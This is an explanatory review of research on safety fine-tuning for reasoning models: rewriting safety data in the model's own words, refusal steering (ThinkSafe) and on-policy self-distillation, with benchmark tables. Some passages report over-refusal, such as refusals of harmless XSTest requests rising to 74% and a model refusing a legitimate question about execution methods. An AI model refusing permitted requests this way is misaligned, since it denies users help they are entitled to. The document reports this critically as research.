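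Fine-tuning on harmless tasks also weakened the model's refusals, and rewriting reduced this effect too. Before fine-tuning, Llama gave safe replies to 99.8% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench dataset. After training on GSM8K answers, the rate was 82.1% with the originals and 87.1% with the rewrites. The difference was larger when the researchers trained the model on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, and attacked it with strings of text designed to make models comply. The safe rate under this attack fell from 88.9% to 26.5% with the original answers but only to 72.7% with the rewritten ones. Yang and colleagues judged safety by searching for keywords, which is a crude method, but judging errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 46 points.

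The researchers also mixed original and rewritten answers in different proportions. As the share of rewritten answers rose, the weights changed less during training and the benchmark scores improved. This fits the conjecture that unfamiliar text does harm by forcing larger changes to the weights, although the evidence comes from one model trained only with LoRA.

### Keeping what the model can already do

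In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave the target model the original solution to a mathematics problem to rewrite only when it could not solve the problem unaided. The model first made ten attempts at each problem. If any were correct, one of these, chosen at random, replaced the original solution. If all ten failed, the model received the original solution with instructions to learn from it and solve the problem again in its own way. It then made ten more attempts, and if any were correct, one of them replaced the original. The original solution stayed in the dataset only if these attempts also failed.

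Of about 48,000 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 60% unaided and another 24% after reading the solution. The remaining 16% kept the original text. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shares were 56%, 34% and 10%. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was as follows.

| Model | Before training | Original solutions | New mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.7 | 23.2 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.4 | 11.4 | 19.1 |

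Training on the original solutions made Llama worse at the subject it was trained on, while training on the mixture improved it. The model wrote more than half of the solutions in each mixture without help, so the table does not show how much rewriting contributed. A further test on Qwen separated the two parts, using a modified form of SFT that multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives the token, which reduces the influence of unlikely tokens. With the original solutions, the average was 36.6%. Replacing only the solutions to problems the model could solve unaided raised it to 38.8%, replacing only those to problems it could solve with help raised it to 38.4%, and replacing both raised it to 42.0%. Rewriting therefore added 1.8 points by itself and 3.2 points when combined with the model's own solutions.

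These methods use a fixed prompt for rewriting. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) instead trains a rewriting agent by reinforcement learning to produce text that is more probable under the target model. The method does not target safety behaviour, and the paper recommends testing a model's refusals before and after training on the rewritten data.

### Rewriting safety data step by step

Xie and colleagues' method, Distribution-Grounded Refinement (DGR), differs from Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning in the input the model receives when it rewrites and in how the researchers check the result.

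The model rewrites the reasoning trace and the answer separately. Each prompt includes a statement that the model is a safety assistant, the original text, and an instruction to restate that text in the model's own words. Both prompts omit the user's question. This probably lowers the risk that a model that usually complies with harmful requests will answer the question instead of rewriting the refusal.

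The rewriting prompts differ by dataset. For DirectRefusal, the model must restate a "refusal statement" and then express a refusal "naturally". The STAR-1 prompts also require it to keep the same safety decision. R1-ACT's harmful examples have no answer, so the model rewrites only the trace, in "a reasoning style native to your model family". For the harmless examples, it rewrites both the trace and the answer.

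Two automatic checks follow. The first limits the output to 5,000 tokens, including any thinking before the rewrite, to remove cases where the model keeps reasoning and never finishes. The second searches for phrases that suggest the model is commenting on the task, such as "rephrase", "here's a rewrite" or "refusal response". Xie and colleagues were concerned that training on such comments would teach the model to discuss its instructions instead of answering users.

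If a rewritten trace or answer fails either check, Xie and colleagues use the original instead. They apply this rule to each part separately, so an example can combine a rewritten trace with an original answer. They don't report how often they did this, so the amount of external text in the rewritten datasets is unknown. Neither check tests whether the rewrite still refuses, whereas Yang and colleagues compared final answers in mathematics.

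The last step is SFT on the user's question followed by the new trace and answer. In the main experiments, Xie and colleagues trained all the weights for five epochs, with the same settings for original and rewritten data.

The columns below show the change, using the earlier invented request to read a flatmate's diary without her noticing. The left column is in the style of STAR-1, and the right column is in the style of a DGR rewrite.

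| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | "Okay, so the user wants to read a flatmate's diary without her knowing. A diary is personal information, and the privacy policy says to refuse when there is no consent. I should decline briefly and maybe suggest talking to her." | "The user wants to read a private diary in secret, which conflicts with the privacy policy. Safety decision: decline. Response plan: refuse politely and suggest a conversation." |
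| Answer | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with reading her diary without permission. You could ask her how she is." | "I can't help you read her diary in secret. If something is worrying you, try talking to her about it." |

If the new trace had begun with "Here's a rewrite of the reasoning", the keyword check would have rejected it, and the training example would have paired the original trace with the new answer.

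### How much reasoning did rewriting save?

Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the original and rewritten versions of three datasets. They averaged its accuracy over GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines.

| Training data | GPQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
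| DirectRefusal, original | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 18.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 48.7 |
| STAR-1, original | 31.3 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 40.7 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 34.8 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 7.6 | 44.1 |
| R1-ACT, original | 24.7 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 4.3 | 21.1 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 31.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 18.9 | 42.3 |

Rewriting recovered 77% of the lost accuracy for DirectRefusal, 58% for R1-ACT and 20% for STAR-1. Average safety rates stayed above 96% with both the original and rewritten versions of each dataset, so a failure to learn to refuse does not explain the recovered accuracy. In a related experiment with 600 DirectRefusal examples, accuracy rose as the model rewrote a larger share of them.

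After training on the rewritten data, the model was still 9 points below its starting average with DirectRefusal, 14 with STAR-1 and 16 with R1-ACT. These losses were much closer together than those from the original datasets, which ranged from 17 to 39 points. One possible reason is that the remaining loss comes from something the three experiments share, such as learning to refuse at all or training every weight for five epochs.

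The large gain on DirectRefusal is surprising because its traces changed so little. In the example that Xie and colleagues print, "I should not answer this question!" became "For safety, I must not answer this question." This is still a single sentence, unlike the long traces that s1.1 normally writes. But the original traces all train the model to produce the same sentence, and even modest variety would weaken that effect. The rewriting prompt contains this fixed sentence but not the user's question, so the model received the same input for all 1,000 traces, and any variety in the results came from random sampling. The gain may come partly from more varied text and not only from text closer to the model's own. Having a different model rewrite the data would help separate these explanations, but Xie and colleagues did not try this.

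Rewriting STAR-1 helped much less, raising scores by 3.4 points on average, and the MMLU-Pro score fell further, from 11.0% to 7.6%. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. A score below that suggests many replies had no usable answer, perhaps because the model refused or because its trace ran past the evaluation's limit of 5,000 tokens. The MMLU-Pro result may therefore reflect missing answers more than lost knowledge. On the other three benchmarks, rewriting raised the STAR-1 average from 50.6% to 56.3%, compared with 67.4% before safety training.

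The small gain on STAR-1 has at least two plausible explanations. DeepSeek-R1 wrote both the STAR-1 traces and the reasoning examples used to train s1.1, so the originals may already have been fairly close to s1.1's own style. This would also explain why the original STAR-1 data did the least damage of the three. Alternatively, the rewriting may not have brought the text any closer to that style. The printed STAR-1 rewrite has the labels "Safety Decision" and "Response Plan", which repeat words from the rewriting prompt and were not in the original.

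Xie and colleagues also tested a larger model, s1.1-32B, on DirectRefusal, replacing MMLU-Pro with AIME 2024 to save computation. Its average accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original data and to 60.1% with the rewritten data, so rewriting recovered 61% of the loss. With the rewritten data, the model came close to its starting score on GSM8K (88.3%, down from 94.1%) but fell further on GPQA (47.0%, down from 60.1%). Its AIME score fell from 26.7% to 20.0% with either version, a difference of two problems.

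### How much does the rewriting prompt matter?

Xie and colleagues tested whether the results depend on the prompt's exact wording. They changed "This is" to "Below is" in the prompt for rewriting DirectRefusal answers, then rewrote the data and trained s1.1-7B again.

| Prompt wording | GPQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is" | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 48.7 |
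| "Below is" | 31.8 | 58.2 | 69.7 | 26.3 | 46.5 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that DGR is robust to the choice of template. Both averages support this, since they are far above the 18.5% for the original data. Scores on individual benchmarks are less stable. The new wording lowered MATH-500 by 7.4 points and raised MMLU-Pro by 6.2, although it barely changed the prompt's meaning.

Such differences probably come from chance variation in the rewrites and in training, and they give a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. The paper reports only one score for each setting. By this standard, the DirectRefusal and R1-ACT gains are too large to be chance, but the 3.4-point gain on STAR-1 is not much bigger than the 2.2-point difference between two nearly identical prompts. The further fall in MMLU-Pro on STAR-1 could also be chance.

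Yang and colleagues ran a similar test, replacing "Using the reference answer as a guide" with "Refer to the reference answer". After training on tool use, the model scored 29.1% on GSM8K with the first wording and 27.4% with the second, compared with 21.5% when it was trained on the original answers.

### Why the rewrites are only approximately on-policy

A strictly on-policy example is a response that the target model samples when it sees only the user's question. DGR produces text under different conditions. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the original text, $t$ the rewriting prompt and $f_\theta$ the target model, the rewrite $\tilde{y}$ and the training loss are

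$$\tilde{y} \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid y, t), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log f_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)$$

The model generates the text conditioned on $y$ and $t$, but training measures the text's probability given $x$ alone, which can be very different. For example, a refusal is likely when the prompt contains a refusal to restate, but unlikely when the prompt contains only a harmful question that the model would normally answer.

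Suppose the model begins half of its rewrites with "I must decline" but begins only one in a thousand of its own replies to the question that way. Training on the rewrites would then push the model toward that opening almost as hard as toward text it would never write. Rewriting can bring the rest of the response closer to what the model would write, but the decision to refuse still comes from the external dataset, so rewriting cannot remove the part of the mismatch that Lee and colleagues showed is unavoidable for any safe dataset.

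DGR also rewrites the reasoning trace and the answer separately, and the model doesn't see the new trace when it writes the new answer. When a reasoning model answers a user, its answer follows from its trace, so the rewritten pair may fit together less naturally than a response the model wrote all at once.

The printed examples also suggest that the rewriting prompt changes the style of the traces. The original STAR-1 and R1-ACT traces read like someone thinking aloud, with openings such as "Okay, so" and remarks about being unsure where to start. The rewrites briefly summarize a conclusion. One R1-ACT rewrite begins, "The request is refused due to the inherent harm". A model might write this way when restating someone else's reasoning, and the rewrites don't look much like the exploratory traces that s1.1 produces for mathematics.

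Xie and colleagues did not report how probable the rewritten datasets were under s1.1 before training, so there is no direct measure of how far DGR reduced the mismatch. Zhao and colleagues measured this for mathematics by comparing the average log-probability that the target model gave to different solutions, where values closer to zero mean more probable text.

| Model and type of problem | Original solution | Model's version | Reduction in distance from zero |
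|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, solved unaided | −184.4 | −83.4 | 55% |
| Qwen, solved after reading the solution | −280.6 | −259.4 | 8% |
| Llama, solved unaided | −193.0 | −127.7 | 34% |
| Llama, solved after reading the solution | −341.6 | −303.4 | 11% |

Solutions that a model wrote unaided were much more probable than the originals, while those it wrote after reading a reference were only slightly more probable. Part of the difference must come from the problems, since a model needs help with the harder ones. The figures also seem to be totals for whole solutions, so length would affect them too. Even so, the figures are a reason to doubt that asking a model to use its own words is enough to produce text it would have written without the reference. Zhao and colleagues point out that the model changes during training, so even perfectly matched data becomes off-policy after the first updates.

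### Related methods for teaching reasoning

Researchers have applied the same idea to distillation unrelated to safety. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models*, leave the teacher's text unchanged and reduce the influence of tokens that the student model is unlikely to write. Their method, DISCORD, multiplies each token's loss by $p_S/(p_S+p_T)$, where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the token's probabilities under the student and the teacher, so a token with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher, DISCORD reached 62.6% on MATH-500, compared with 58.0% for ordinary SFT, but scored slightly lower on GSM8K (83.0% compared with 83.5%). Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, have a separate model edit the student's own attempts at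 a question. They then train on whichever version, original or edited, makes the correct answer most probable under a frozen copy of the student. With this method, called REDIST, Qwen3-8B trained on one set of multi-step reading questions (MuSiQue) and improved from 51.6% to 68.6% on a different set (2Wiki). Training on the student's unedited traces gave only 52.1%. When the editing model wrote new traces without seeing the student's attempt, the score fell to 48.3%, below the starting score. In this experiment, another model could write the final text without lowering the student's accuracy, as long as it built on the student's own reasoning.

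## Can a model write its own safety data without an outside source?

On-policy rewriting starts with a safe response from an outside source. A model could also write the whole response from the prompt alone. But a model that needs safety training complies with many harmful requests and rarely produces refusals to them that it can learn from. ThinkSafe, the method of Lee and colleagues, addresses this with refusal steering, which adds an instruction to refuse while the model writes the data and removes that instruction for training.

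Models trained this way became much safer and kept nearly all of their reasoning ability. But external data did little damage in many of the same tests, so the advantage of self-generated data was usually small.

### Why filtering alone fails

The simplest approach is to sample the model's own responses to harmful prompts and keep the safe ones. This is ideal in theory, because no safe data can be closer to a model than its own safe responses in their natural proportions, but how well it works depends on how often the model responds safely.

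Lee and colleagues had Qwen3, a family of open reasoning models from Alibaba, generate its own safety data without an instruction to refuse. They followed SafeChain's rule of keeping a prompt only if all five sampled responses pass Llama-Guard. If the model responds safely to a prompt with probability $\alpha$, the rule keeps that prompt with probability $\alpha^5$, which is 95% when $\alpha$ is 0.99, 59% when it is 0.9, and 3% when it is 0.5. The rule therefore discards most of the prompts on which the model needs training.

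The researchers measured safety as the average of four rates, where lower is better: harmful responses on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and refusals of harmless XSTest requests. Qwen3-8B scored 19.6% before training and 21.3% after training on the unsteered data, compared with 4.5% after ThinkSafe. So data can match a model's own writing very closely without making the model safer.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of steering, because ThinkSafe also drops the rule that five responses must pass. A fairer baseline would keep sampling until every prompt had one safe response. If the model responds safely to a prompt with probability $\alpha$, this takes $1/\alpha$ attempts on average, which is two when $\alpha = 1/2$ and a thousand when $\alpha = 1/1000$. Steering should matter most for prompts to which the model rarely responds safely.

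### How refusal steering works

ThinkSafe takes harmful and harmless prompts from SafeChain but uses none of SafeChain's responses. A frozen copy of the target model writes one response to each prompt. ThinkSafe inserts "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." before each harmful prompt and leaves harmless prompts unchanged. It then discards every response that Llama-Guard classifies as unsafe.

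The target model trains on the remaining data with the added instruction removed from the prompts, so it learns to refuse without being told to. Training lasts three epochs and uses LoRA on two of the weight matrices in each attention layer. Because the dataset stays fixed, the method requires much less compute than generating new responses during training.

The method relies on the model already knowing what is harmful, and In and colleagues found that reasoning models know this. Lee and colleagues warn that the method may not work on a base model that never had safety training.

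Steering was very effective for most of the models tested. Llama-Guard rejected only 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's steered responses to harmful prompts and 4.84% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The highest rate was 12.86%, for R1-1.5B, and Llama-Guard also rejected 11.01% of that model's responses to harmless prompts.

The model's reasoning may mention the added instruction. For the earlier invented request to read a flatmate's diary, the model might write, "The user wants to read a private diary in secret. This prompt is marked as harmful, and I can see why. I should refuse." During training, this trace follows the question without the instruction, so it refers to a label that isn't there. A safety classifier would still accept it. Xie and colleagues searched their rewrites for such comments, but ThinkSafe has only the safety filter.

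The exact instruction affected safety more than reasoning. Lee and colleagues compared four versions on Qwen3-0.6B. Safety was similar when they moved the original instruction to the end of the prompt, but asking the model to evaluate the risks or examine the user's intent before refusing produced less safe models. Reasoning scores were about the same with all four.

### Where steering fails

Steering works less well on requests that a model does not treat as clearly harmful. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) applied the ThinkSafe recipe to requests for political manipulation and propaganda, which a public service might want its assistant to refuse. Qwen3-8B refused only 9.47% of such requests before training. After one steered attempt per prompt, 8,009 of about 40,000 prompts (19.88%) had no acceptable refusal.

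The filter was also stricter. López-Ávila and colleagues used another classifier, WildGuard, to check that each response was a refusal, whereas Llama-Guard accepts any response it classifies as safe. Both differences probably contributed to the much higher failure rate.

Dropping the failed prompts would remove the ones that are hardest to get the model to refuse. López-Ávila and colleagues therefore retried them with up to four levels of increasingly forceful instructions, which left only 79 prompts without a refusal. Training on the completed set of refusals raised the refusal rate on political requests to 84.75%. It also raised refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 2% to 74%, because the training set contained no harmless prompts. ThinkSafe includes harmless prompts, and Qwen3-8B refused only 1.2% of the XSTest requests after training on ThinkSafe's data.

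### When is steered data closer than a teacher's?

Steering changes the mix of refusals that a model writes, so steered data is not exactly what the model would produce without steering. Lee and colleagues prove a theorem that compares this distortion with the mismatch in a teacher model's data. The theorem builds on their result that any safe dataset has some unavoidable mismatch with the target model, plus an additional mismatch that depends on the data's source.

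Let $\lambda$ be the share of harmful prompts. Let $G_b$ and $G_h$ be the teacher's average excess on harmless and harmful prompts, and $H$ the average excess that steering causes on harmful prompts. If $K_T$ and $K_{TS}$ are the average KL divergences of the teacher's data and ThinkSafe's data from the untrained target model, then

$$K_T - K_{TS} = (1-\lambda)\,G_b + \lambda\,G_h - \lambda H$$

The unavoidable part is the same for both datasets, so it cancels. ThinkSafe has no excess on harmless prompts because the model answers them without steering. Its data is closer to the target model than the teacher's data whenever the teacher's total excess, $(1-\lambda)G_b + \lambda G_h$, is larger than ThinkSafe's, $\lambda H$.

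Lee and colleagues also give an upper limit on $H$. For each safe response $y$ to a harmful prompt $x$, let $w_x(y)$ be its probability with the instruction divided by its probability without it. Let $V_x$ be the variance of this ratio over the model's own safe responses, divided by the square of its mean. Then

$$H \le \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log(1+V_x)\right]$$

where the average runs over harmful prompts. Replacing $H$ with this limit gives a sufficient condition for ThinkSafe's data to be closer:

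$$(1-\lambda)\,G_b + \lambda\,G_h > \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log(1+V_x)\right]$$

If the instruction makes every safe response more probable by the same factor, $V_x$ is zero and steering causes no distortion. If the instruction favours some refusals over others, $V_x$ is positive.

The earlier example of two refusal styles shows both possibilities. Without steering, two thirds of the model's refusals were in style A, while the teacher preferred style B and had an excess of 0.704 nats. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of each style to 0.49. Refusals are now evenly split, which gives

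$$H = 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.667} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.333} = 0.059 \text{ nats}$$

$V_x$ is 0.125, so the upper limit is $\log 1.125 = 0.118$ nats. Both figures are far below the teacher's excess. But if the instruction made the model use style B in 99% of its refusals, $H$ would be 1.036 nats. On this prompt, the model's steered refusals would then be further from its natural ones than the teacher's refusals are.

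Lee and colleagues do not estimate $H$ or $V_x$ for a real model, so the theorem does not show that ThinkSafe's data is closer than a given teacher's. Small distortions at each token could also add up to a large one over a long reasoning trace.

Even when the condition holds, training on text close to a model's own outputs does not guarantee that the model keeps its reasoning, because the theorem describes only the training text.

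### How much reasoning did the models keep?

Lee and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models and three of DeepSeek's distilled models on ThinkSafe data and on several external datasets. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA, with eight attempts at each question.

| Target model | Before training | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
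| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.95 | 40.62 | 39.86 | 41.69 | 43.97 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.87 | 63.98 | 60.93 | 65.02 | 64.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.47 | 74.29 | 73.93 | 74.62 | 77.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.08 | 77.98 | 78.68 | 78.59 | 78.42 |
| R1-1.5B | 53.77 | 52.87 | 53.54 | 52.20 | 57.30 |
| R1-7B | 69.18 | 67.64 | 69.30 | 68.19 | 69.61 |
| R1-8B | 67.68 | 62.94 | 64.07 | 64.51 | 67.57 |

No model lost more than one point of accuracy with ThinkSafe. Its advantage was clearest on R1-8B, which kept almost all of its accuracy with ThinkSafe but lost 3 to 5 points with each external dataset in the table. ThinkSafe also gave the best safety average on six of the seven models. On Qwen3-4B, for instance, harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 38.21% to 9.63%. The exception was R1-8B, which kept more of its reasoning with ThinkSafe than with STAR-1 but was less safe, with a safety average of 19.09% compared with 13.59%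 (lower is safer).

SafeChain is the most direct comparison, because it uses the same prompts and number of epochs as ThinkSafe. ThinkSafe scored 3 to 4 points higher on five models and about the same on the other two, Qwen3-8B and R1-7B. It also scored about 3 points higher on two larger models. Qwen3-14B went from 82.56% to 82.12% with ThinkSafe and 79.06% with SafeChain, and Qwen3-32B went from 82.69% to 82.85% with ThinkSafe and 79.82% with SafeChain. The difference may not come entirely from who wrote the responses, since SafeChain's writer had no instruction to refuse.

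The external datasets reduced reasoning scores far less here than in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Averaged over the seven models in the table, DirectRefusal and SafeChain each lowered reasoning scores by 1.5 points and STAR-1 lowered them by 0.9, while Xie and colleagues measured losses of 17 to 39 points on s1.1-7B. Lee and colleagues trained every model with LoRA, including those that used external data, whereas Xie and colleagues trained all the weights. Self-generated data therefore had little safety tax to remove, and the results do not show how ThinkSafe would perform when all the weights are trained.

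The gains also warrant caution. More than half of Qwen3-4B's 2.7-point improvement and most of R1-1.5B's 3.5-point improvement came from the 30 AIME problems. When Lee and colleagues replaced Llama-Guard with WildGuard as the filter, R1-8B's score fell from 67.57% to 66.25%, while R1-7B's rose from 69.61% to 70.63%. Differences of about a point between methods are therefore hard to interpret.

The Qwen3-8B results are evidence against a simple link between external data and lost reasoning. All three external datasets in the table raised the model's average, and two raised it slightly more than ThinkSafe did. Most of the gain with DirectRefusal came from GPQA, which rose from 50.69% to 59.41%. A thousand refusals with the same one-sentence trace can't have taught the model graduate-level science. More likely, the original model lost marks for some other reason, such as unfinished or badly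 formatted answers, and several kinds of further training corrected this.

The SafePath method also preserved Qwen3-8B's reasoning, although it used a fixed phrase that the model had not written. It trains a model to begin its trace with "Let's think about safety first" on harmful prompts and lets the model write the rest of the response. With the same prompts as ThinkSafe, SafePath scored 78.39% on the reasoning tests, compared with 78.50% for ThinkSafe, but its safety average was worse (11.50% compared with 4.50%, where lower is better). A few words of outside text do not seem to harm reasoning when the model writes everything that follows.

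### Low perplexity without better reasoning

Lee and colleagues also measured how predictable each dataset was to the untrained target models, and ThinkSafe's data had the lowest perplexity at every model size. On Qwen3-1.7B, it was 1.55 for ThinkSafe and 7.35 for STAR-1, which means the model gave a typical token a probability of about 65% in its own data and 14% in STAR-1.

Lee and colleagues sampled the data at a setting that favours likely tokens. This makes the text less varied, so the gap somewhat overstates the difference in KL divergence. But the gap is so large that STAR-1 was very likely much further from the model's own writing.

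Yet Qwen3-1.7B scored slightly higher on reasoning after STAR-1 (65.02%) than after ThinkSafe (64.39%), and both scores were within a point of its score before training. So a large data mismatch did not measurably harm reasoning in this case, at least when training used LoRA and only 1,000 examples.

### Did mismatch or a weak teacher cause the 22.6-point loss?

In the ThinkSafe paper, Lee and colleagues had two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-1.5B, each write a dataset by refusal steering, then trained each model on the other's data. R1-1.5B's safety average improved by 14.3 points. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy, the largest loss in the paper, compared with 0.5 when it trained on its own data.

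Lee and colleagues conclude that similar size does not prevent the loss, which fits the mismatch hypothesis. But R1-1.5B was also the weaker model, averaging 53.77% on reasoning against Qwen3-1.7B's 64.87%. Its answers to harmless prompts probably contained more mistakes and confused reasoning, and Qwen3-1.7B may have learned these along with the style.

Two results suggest that poor answers only partly explain the loss of reasoning. First, Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points and ended at about 42%, well below its teacher, R1-1.5B. Second, R1-1.5B's reasoning also declined when it learned from Qwen3-1.7B, the stronger model. Similarly, training R1-7B on data from the stronger Qwen3-8B improved its safety by 25.3 points but weakened its reasoning.

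Other results suggest that quality did matter. SafeChain uses prompts from the same source, with responses from a much larger DeepSeek model, and Qwen3-1.7B lost only 3.9 points after training on it. If an unfamiliar DeepSeek style were the main problem, SafeChain should have done similar damage. The small model's data must have been either much less like Qwen3-1.7B's own outputs than SafeChain was, or worse in some other way.

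Formatting could also have contributed. DeepSeek's distilled models omit the marker that normally opens a reasoning trace, while Qwen3 models write it. If the researchers did not add the missing marker, the training data would have taught Qwen3-1.7B to begin its responses in an unusual format. The paper does not describe how they handled this. Researchers could separate these explanations by correcting the format and keeping only harmless prompts that both models answered equally well.

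Lee and colleagues also tried larger teachers from the student's own model family, which should reduce the difference in style while improving the answers. These teachers gave no consistent advantage over self-generated data. However, the paper reports these results as a ratio of reasoning gained to safety gained, which can rise simply because a model's safety improved less.

### Using the model that taught the target model to reason

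A developer could also take safety data from a model closely related to the target. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) describes safety training for DeepSeek's distilled models on 15,000 traces from their original teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which generated them under explicit instructions on when and how to refuse.

The design resembles refusal steering, except that the target model's teacher writes the training data. *RealSafe-R1* reports that its models better resist harmful requests and jailbreaks, and attributes their preserved reasoning to keeping the training data within the models' original distribution.

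That explanation is plausible, but a distilled model only approximates its teacher. STAR-1 also consists of traces by DeepSeek-R1, and in Lee and colleagues' tests, R1-7B lost 1.0 points after training on it, R1-1.5B lost 1.6 and R1-8B lost 3.2. These losses show that text by DeepSeek-R1 is not always harmless to the models distilled from it, but they don't refute the explanation, because STAR-1 differs from the RealSafe-R1 data in its prompts and written policies.

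In one example from *RealSafe-R1*, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model answered "What are ways of executing a person?" by listing historical and current methods of execution, while the safety-trained version refused. The paper presents the refusal as an improvement, but the question could come from someone studying capital punishment.

### Revising the model's own answers

A model can also revise its own first answer into a better one. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to make replies to sensitive requests more helpful while keeping them safe. The target model first answers the request. It then rewrites the request as a safer one, assuming that the user has a legitimate need, and revises its answer to serve that need. The model is then trained with SFT on the original request paired with the revised answer.

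The rewriting still relies on some outside help. It follows a written set of principles drawn partly from John Stuart Mill's argument that only harm to others justifies restricting a person's freedom. GPT-5.4 turned these principles into rules for five types of harm. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, compared each revised answer with the first one, and the researchers kept only the revisions it judged more helpful.

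The researchers took 939 requests from the DoNotAnswer dataset and 3,267 from the English part of LinguaSafe, and used 80% of them for training. They also trained each target model on revised answers by a larger teacher, Qwen3.5-122B. They then used Gemma to compare each trained model's replies with those of the original model. The table shows how often Gemma rated each model's reply as more helpful, with ties omitted.

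| Target model | Own data: trained / original better (%) | Teacher's data: trained / original better (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.7 / 9.1 | 83.4 / 16.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.1 / 16.4 | 57.9 / 40.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.0 / 8.4 | 63.8 / 24.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.4 / 23.0 | 58.1 / 27.1 |
| Phi-4 | 64.5 / 19.2 | 74.2 / 18.6 |
| Mistral-24B | 38.4 / 54.3 | 40.0 / 55.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.2 / 60.8 | 57.7 / 41.3 |

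The four Llama and Qwen models improved more with their own data than with the teacher's, although the teacher was larger than any of them. Phi-4 and Mistral-7B did better with the teacher's data, and Mistral-24B got worse with either. Manoranjan and colleagues list Phi-4 among the models that did better with their own data, but their detailed results show the opposite. Mistral-7B often repeated its first answer instead of revising it, so its own data gave it little to learn from.

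Gemma both selected the training examples and judged the results, which could favour the method. Two other judges agreed with Gemma on helpfulness in 74% to 92% of comparisons across four of the models. On a sample of 50 comparisons, Gemma matched the majority view of human annotators 75.5% of the time.

These tests show that the better source of training data can depend on the target model. A model that writes poor revisions may learn more from a teacher's text, even if that text is less like its own. The tests measure helpfulness and safety, so they can't show whether self-generated data preserves mathematical or scientific reasoning.

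## Is rewritten data enough, or must a model train on its current outputs?

A model changes during training, so even data it wrote itself, as in ThinkSafe, soon becomes off-policy in the strict sense because it comes from an outdated version of the model. Lee and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. The alternative is for the model to write new responses throughout training and learn from those.

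Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, using a method called OPSA. It made their models safer than ThinkSafe did and preserved more of their reasoning accuracy. But OPSA differs from ThinkSafe in several ways, so the gain may not come from the new responses. This kind of training also takes much more computing time.

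### Why a fixed dataset goes out of date

When a model trains on its own unfiltered responses, the pushes on each token cancel only while the model still writes as it did when it produced those responses. In the earlier example, the model opens 1% of its traces with "I". Suppose that learning to refuse has raised this to 5% on harmless prompts. In the old data for those prompts, "I" still opens 1% of the traces, so the average gradient on its logit is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, which pushes the probability back down. In new responses from the current model, "I" opens 5% of the traces, so the pushes cancel and the probability stays at 5%.

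On harmless prompts, then, old data has an advantage, because it pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. New samples alone would not.

Fixed data leaves gaps on harmful prompts. Most of ThinkSafe's traces move toward a refusal from the start because the model wrote them under an instruction to refuse. A partly trained model might still begin its trace about the flatmate's diary with "She's probably out on weekday mornings", and the data may have no example of moving from such a sentence to a refusal. Training on the model's current outputs can correct it at the point where it goes wrong.

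Research on other kinds of fine-tuning suggests that models forget less when they train on their current outputs. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found severe forgetting when a model trained on data it had generated before training began, but little with reinforcement learning, which generates new data at every step. Generating the data again at the start of each epoch could be enough to reduce forgetting. Reinforcement learning samples from the current model and also makes bad responses less likely, and Shenfeld and colleagues tested which of these features matters. A model trained on its current samples, but without using the bad ones, stayed about as close to the original model as one trained with full reinforcement learning. A model trained with a method that used bad responses from an external model drifted much further.

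ThinkSafe doesn't quite fit this pattern. It also uses data generated once, yet its models lost almost no reasoning accuracy. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues trained with LoRA, which limits how much the model can change.

### One training step in OPSA

OPSA uses two copies of the target model. It trains one copy and freezes the other, which receives an extra instruction. Fu and colleagues adapted this design from work on reasoning problems, where the frozen copy receives a verified solution instead of the instruction.

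Suppose the prompt is the request to read the flatmate's diary. The model in training samples a full response, with no added instruction. At each position in that response, the frozen copy receives an instruction to refuse, the same prompt, and the response so far, and computes the probability of every possible next token without generating any text. Training then shifts the model's probabilities at each position towards the copy's. Each round covers 128 prompts and updates the weights twice, after which the model writes new responses.

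For harmless prompts, the copy is instructed to answer helpfully, without refusing or adding disclaimers. The trained model never sees either instruction, so it has to learn the behaviour itself.

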